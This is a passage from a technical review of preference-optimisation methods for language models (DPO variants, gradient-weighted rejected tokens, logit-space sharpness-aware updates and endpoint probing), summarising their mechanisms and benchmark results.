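The gate kept the probability of the preferred responses from falling, but it reduced the gap by about 40%. DPO-Shift changed very little, as one would expect if its push is weaker but lasts longer. Training first on both responses, Ren and Sutherland's remedy for squeezing, didn't protect the preferred responses here either. IPO, which only trains toward a fixed gap, prevented most of the fall without a gate. The unrelated text includes shuffled words and other nonsense, so a fall in its probability isn't necessarily harmful.

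With the gate, the preferred responses gained probability in all four models (up to 7 billion parameters) on both datasets. The drop under DPO had sometimes been small, such as 0.06 for LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH.

Better probabilities may not mean better answers, and there is little evidence about the answers. The paper reports no standard benchmark results, only a pilot in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 chose between two models' answers to 30 prompts. The gated version won all 32 comparisons, with reported win rates of 52.0% to 68.7%. Each comparison used two runs on the same prompts with no ties allowed, but 60 judgements can't produce either percentage exactly, so some detail of the procedure is missing. Both kinds of model often got stuck in loops. When one prompt asked for a description of the sea, the DPO model repeated "flat" over 50 times, and the gated model switched to instructions for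 3D modelling before it also looped.

### Sparing the useful parts of a rejected answer

A multiplier or gate treats all the tokens in a rejected response alike, including the correct ones. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give each rejected token its own weight. Before training, they compute the gradient $g_t^-$ that would make rejected token $t$ more likely. They then compare it with two other gradients, one for the preferred response in the same pair and one averaged over all preferred responses in the dataset:

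$$s_t = \max\big(g_t^-\!\cdot g^+_{\text{pair}},\; g_t^-\!\cdot g^+_{\text{global}}\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A high score means that penalising the token would undo some of what the model learns from the preferred responses, so the token gets a low weight. The ratio inside $\sigma$ lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Their average is 0.489. The method therefore roughly halves the overall penalty and puts more of what remains on low-scoring tokens.

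In one example, a rejected answer wrongly calls an acidic oxide "strongly basic". The word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it isn't. To keep the calculation manageable, Dutulescu and colleagues measure gradients in a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The calculation still takes 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but its results can be reused for every later run on the same data.

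The comparison of GAW-PO with DPO started from the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B and used about 209,000 preference pairs from the model's developers. The average score over 11 benchmarks was 39.9 after SFT, 41.0 after DPO and 42.0 after GAW-PO. GAW-PO beat DPO by 4.4 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but scored 3.5 points lower than DPO on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and also fell below the SFT model there. The comparison is not quite fair, because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's.

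In a second experiment, both methods used the higher learning rate while $\beta$ varied. Lowering $\beta$ makes training more aggressive, because the two responses have to move further apart in log probability before the shared weight fades. A margin of 4 takes a difference of 40 when $\beta = 0.1$, but 2,000 when $\beta = 0.002$. DPO did best at about 0.02 and had lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, where its average of 47.8 was better than DPO's at any value.

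At $\beta = 0.002$, Dutulescu and colleagues also tested two simpler ways to reduce the penalty. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, and the other gave each token a random weight.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (SFT only) | 39.9 | 68.8 | 5.7 | 66.8 |
| Same for all tokens | 45.7 | 62.4 | 17.1 | 68.0 |
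| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 | 16.7 | 67.9 |
| From gradients | 47.8 | 75.4 | 16.8 | 70.0 |

The version with equal weights is DPO-Shift with $f = 0.489$. A similar value removed much of DPO's benefit in the MT-Bench experiment, but here it prevented a collapse and produced a better model than DPO did at ordinary settings. So the right strength for the push seems to depend on how aggressive the rest of the training is. The earlier experiment used a learning rate about one-seventeenth as high, and probably never reached the point where a full push becomes destructive.

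The code scores show most clearly that the push can damage a particular ability. With equal weights, accuracy on HumanEval+ fell below its level after SFT, although mathematics improved greatly. The gradient-based weights prevented this fall, and HumanEval+ accounts for over half of their advantage over equal weights. Correct and incorrect programs share a lot of text, so it makes sense that an indiscriminate penalty would hurt code most. But the result is sensitive to the number of average directions used for the preferred responses. When Dutulescu and colleagues used two instead of one, HumanEval+ accuracy fell to 63.0, and with four it returned to 75.6.

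### Acting on curvature

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change how training follows its gradient. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an older method, first takes a small trial step in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient there and then applies it from the original position. This steers training away from places where the loss curves sharply. Luo and colleagues take the trial step only in the output layer, whose weights are $W$:

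$$W_{\text{trial}} = W + \rho\, \frac{\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\lVert \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \rVert}$$

The output layer holds 4.6% of the parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. Training Pythia-2.8B this way takes only 2–3% longer.

The argument for doing this starts from the prediction error, which is the difference between the model's probabilities and the target. Luo and colleagues split the error into components $e_k$, each along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda_k$. One step changes each component by

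$$e_k \;\to\; \big(1 - \eta\mu\,[\,\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2\,]\big)\, e_k$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is a positive constant and $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled version of $\rho$. In this notation, a push against a rejected response has a negative $\eta$, so the components grow, and those with the highest curvature grow fastest. Luo and colleagues identify this growth as the source of the squeezing effect. If $\tilde\rho$ is negative too, the second term slows the growth. With $\eta\mu = -0.1$ and $\tilde\rho = -1$, a component with curvature 0.5 grows by 2.5% per step instead of 5%, while one with curvature 0.1 grows by 0.9% instead of 1%. In practice the trial step uses a positive $\rho$, because ordinary DPO code puts the minus sign in the loss and not in the learning rate.

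The derivation assumes that the model's hidden vectors stay fixed. Razin and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, the preferred response can't lose probability when answers are one token long. The theory therefore covers squeezing but not all of likelihood displacement, although Luo and colleagues treat the two as one phenomenon. In real training of GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of the preferred responses and stopped the most likely responses from gaining probability.

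| Test | Model | DPO | DPO with trial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, win rate against SFT | Pythia-2.8B | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Dialogues, win rate against preferred responses | Pythia-2.8B | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Summaries, win rate against SFT | Pythia-2.8B | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, win rate against preferred responses | Pythia-2.8B | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 13.9% |
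| Arena-Hard (difficult chat prompts) | Mistral-7B | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| MT-Bench | Mistral-7B | 5.49 | 5.79 |

All seven scores improved, but the method needs careful tuning. Luo and colleagues chose $\rho$ from three values, and in two of the four Pythia comparisons, the two they didn't choose did worse than plain DPO.

They also repeated Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. Plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 77.0%, far less than the fall to 54.8% in the original experiment, perhaps because the training settings differed. The rate was 81.4% with the trial step, 84.6% with filtering the data by CHES score alone, and 93.2% with both. The methods ranked in the same order on held-out prompts, but there were only about 65 of these, so the trial step produced just three more refusals than plain DPO.

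### Less suppression or more reinforcement

In training runs of ordinary strength, these changes to the loss or the update improved on DPO by about one point on an average of benchmarks, 0.2 to 0.3 points on MT-Bench, or 1 to 5 points in win rate. Each method also adds at least one setting to tune, and researchers rarely tuned plain DPO as carefully. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Such small gains on mostly small models don't establish that the downward push does serious harm in normal use. DPO with the full downward push still beat SFT on MT-Bench and on the average of Olmo 3's benchmarks.

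*GAW-PO* gives stronger evidence, but about harsher training. When $\beta$ was very low, training produced a broken model unless the penalty was reduced, and reducing it produced the best model in the experiment.

Even there, the cause of a better score isn't certain. Any change that shrinks the rejected response's term inside the loss also makes the shared weight fade later, so the preferred response gets a stronger upward push for longer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* presents this as a second benefit of the gate and reports that the shared weight shrank more slowly with the gate in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. A better score could therefore come from less suppression, more reinforcement, or both. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure the two halves of an update separately.

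### Scoring each half against the final answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, developed such a measurement, which they call endpoint probing. They train a model to the end and record its answers to a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the endpoints. They then go back to earlier checkpoints and ask whether each half of the update at that point would have made the endpoints more likely. The score is

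$$\delta(\mathcal{L}) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the average negative log probability of the endpoints, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the part of the training loss under examination. A positive score means that the part moves the model towards its own final answers.

Gradients are additive, so the scores of the two halves sum to the score of the whole update. For example, if the endpoint gradient is (1, 2), the preferred half's gradient is (1, 1) and the rejected half's is (2, −2), the halves score 3 and −2, and the whole update scores 1. The score approximates the effect of a small step. Wang and colleagues compared it with the actual effect of single steps under DPO and PPO, and the two matched almost perfectly.

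| Training | Preferred or rewarded half | Rejected or penalised half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | (none) | towards endpoints | towards |
| DPO, familiar prompts | towards | no clear effect | towards |
| DPO, unfamiliar prompts, early | towards | away | towards |
| DPO, unfamiliar prompts, late | away | towards | towards |
| PPO, unfamiliar prompts | towards | away | near zero, slightly away |
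| GRPO, held-out prompts | towards | away | fluctuates around zero |

The NPO runs used small Llama 3.2 models and TOFU's invented authors. NPO has no preferred responses, so the downward push alone led these models to their final answers. This is consistent with the idea that penalizing one answer implicitly selects others.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback. They took the familiar prompts from the same dataset and the unfamiliar ones from Anthropic's collection of helpfulness dialogues. The rejected half led towards the final answers only on the unfamiliar prompts, and only later in training. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar switch. Wang and colleagues suggest this may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

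Squeezing alone probably doesn't explain the late effect, because it should have had the same effect on the familiar prompts, and no such effect appeared there. It is a plausible explanation otherwise, since the endpoints are the answers the final model gives when it always picks the most likely token, and squeezing would favour that kind of output.

A half can have a negative score and still help training. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the rejected half early in DPO training and, in a separate run, the preferred half late in training. Each half had a negative score on unfamiliar prompts at the stage when they removed it, yet both removals lowered the win rate. They conclude that the half that isn't leading restrains the one that is.

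In PPO and GRPO, the penalised half continued to counteract the rewarded half. Wang and colleagues think this keeps the model exploring alternatives instead of settling on the answers it already produces most often. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show that the alternatives were any better, because a run that ended with bad answers could have equally orderly scores.

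These findings limit what the squeezing effect can explain. Ren and Sutherland's theory describes where probability goes when one step pushes an answer down. In composite training, the next step starts from a changed model, and the upward push may have undone or redirected the shift. Wang and colleagues accept the theory for single steps and for training with negative examples alone, but object to treating its prediction as a steady influence on the final model. Ren and Sutherland measured a drop in probabilities over many epochs of DPO, but that drop combines the effects of the upward and downward pushes, so the measurement can't show that the downward push alone caused it.

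### Changing the push during training

Wang and colleagues used the switch in DPO to design a loss that changes its emphasis over time. With $\mathcal{L}^+$ and $\mathcal{L}^-$ as the preferred and rejected halves, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = 2(1 - \lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^+ + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^-$$

where $\lambda_t$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between two chosen training steps. At $\lambda_t = 0.5$ this is ordinary DPO. At 0 the model learns only from preferred responses, and at 1 only from rejected ones. Since removing either half had done harm, the schedule probably works best when the two steps are far enough apart to keep both halves active for most of the run.

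For PPO and GRPO, a factor $\lambda_t$ multiplies the penalised half of the loss and leaves the rewarded half unchanged. Three schedules for $\lambda_t$ were tested. The first weakens the penalty at regular intervals, and the second holds it at a fixed level above or below normal. The third, for GRPO only, strengthens the penalty as the model improves, measured by how often every answer in a group succeeds.

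The tests of staged DPO and PPO used chat prompts and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tests of staged GRPO used function calling, customer-service tasks and mathematics, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The staged versions had higher average scores than the originals in every comparison, over three runs each. Because the schedules offer many choices, some of the improvement may again come from extra tuning. Some of the schedules increase the push against bad answers for at least part of the run, so the results don't support always weakening it.
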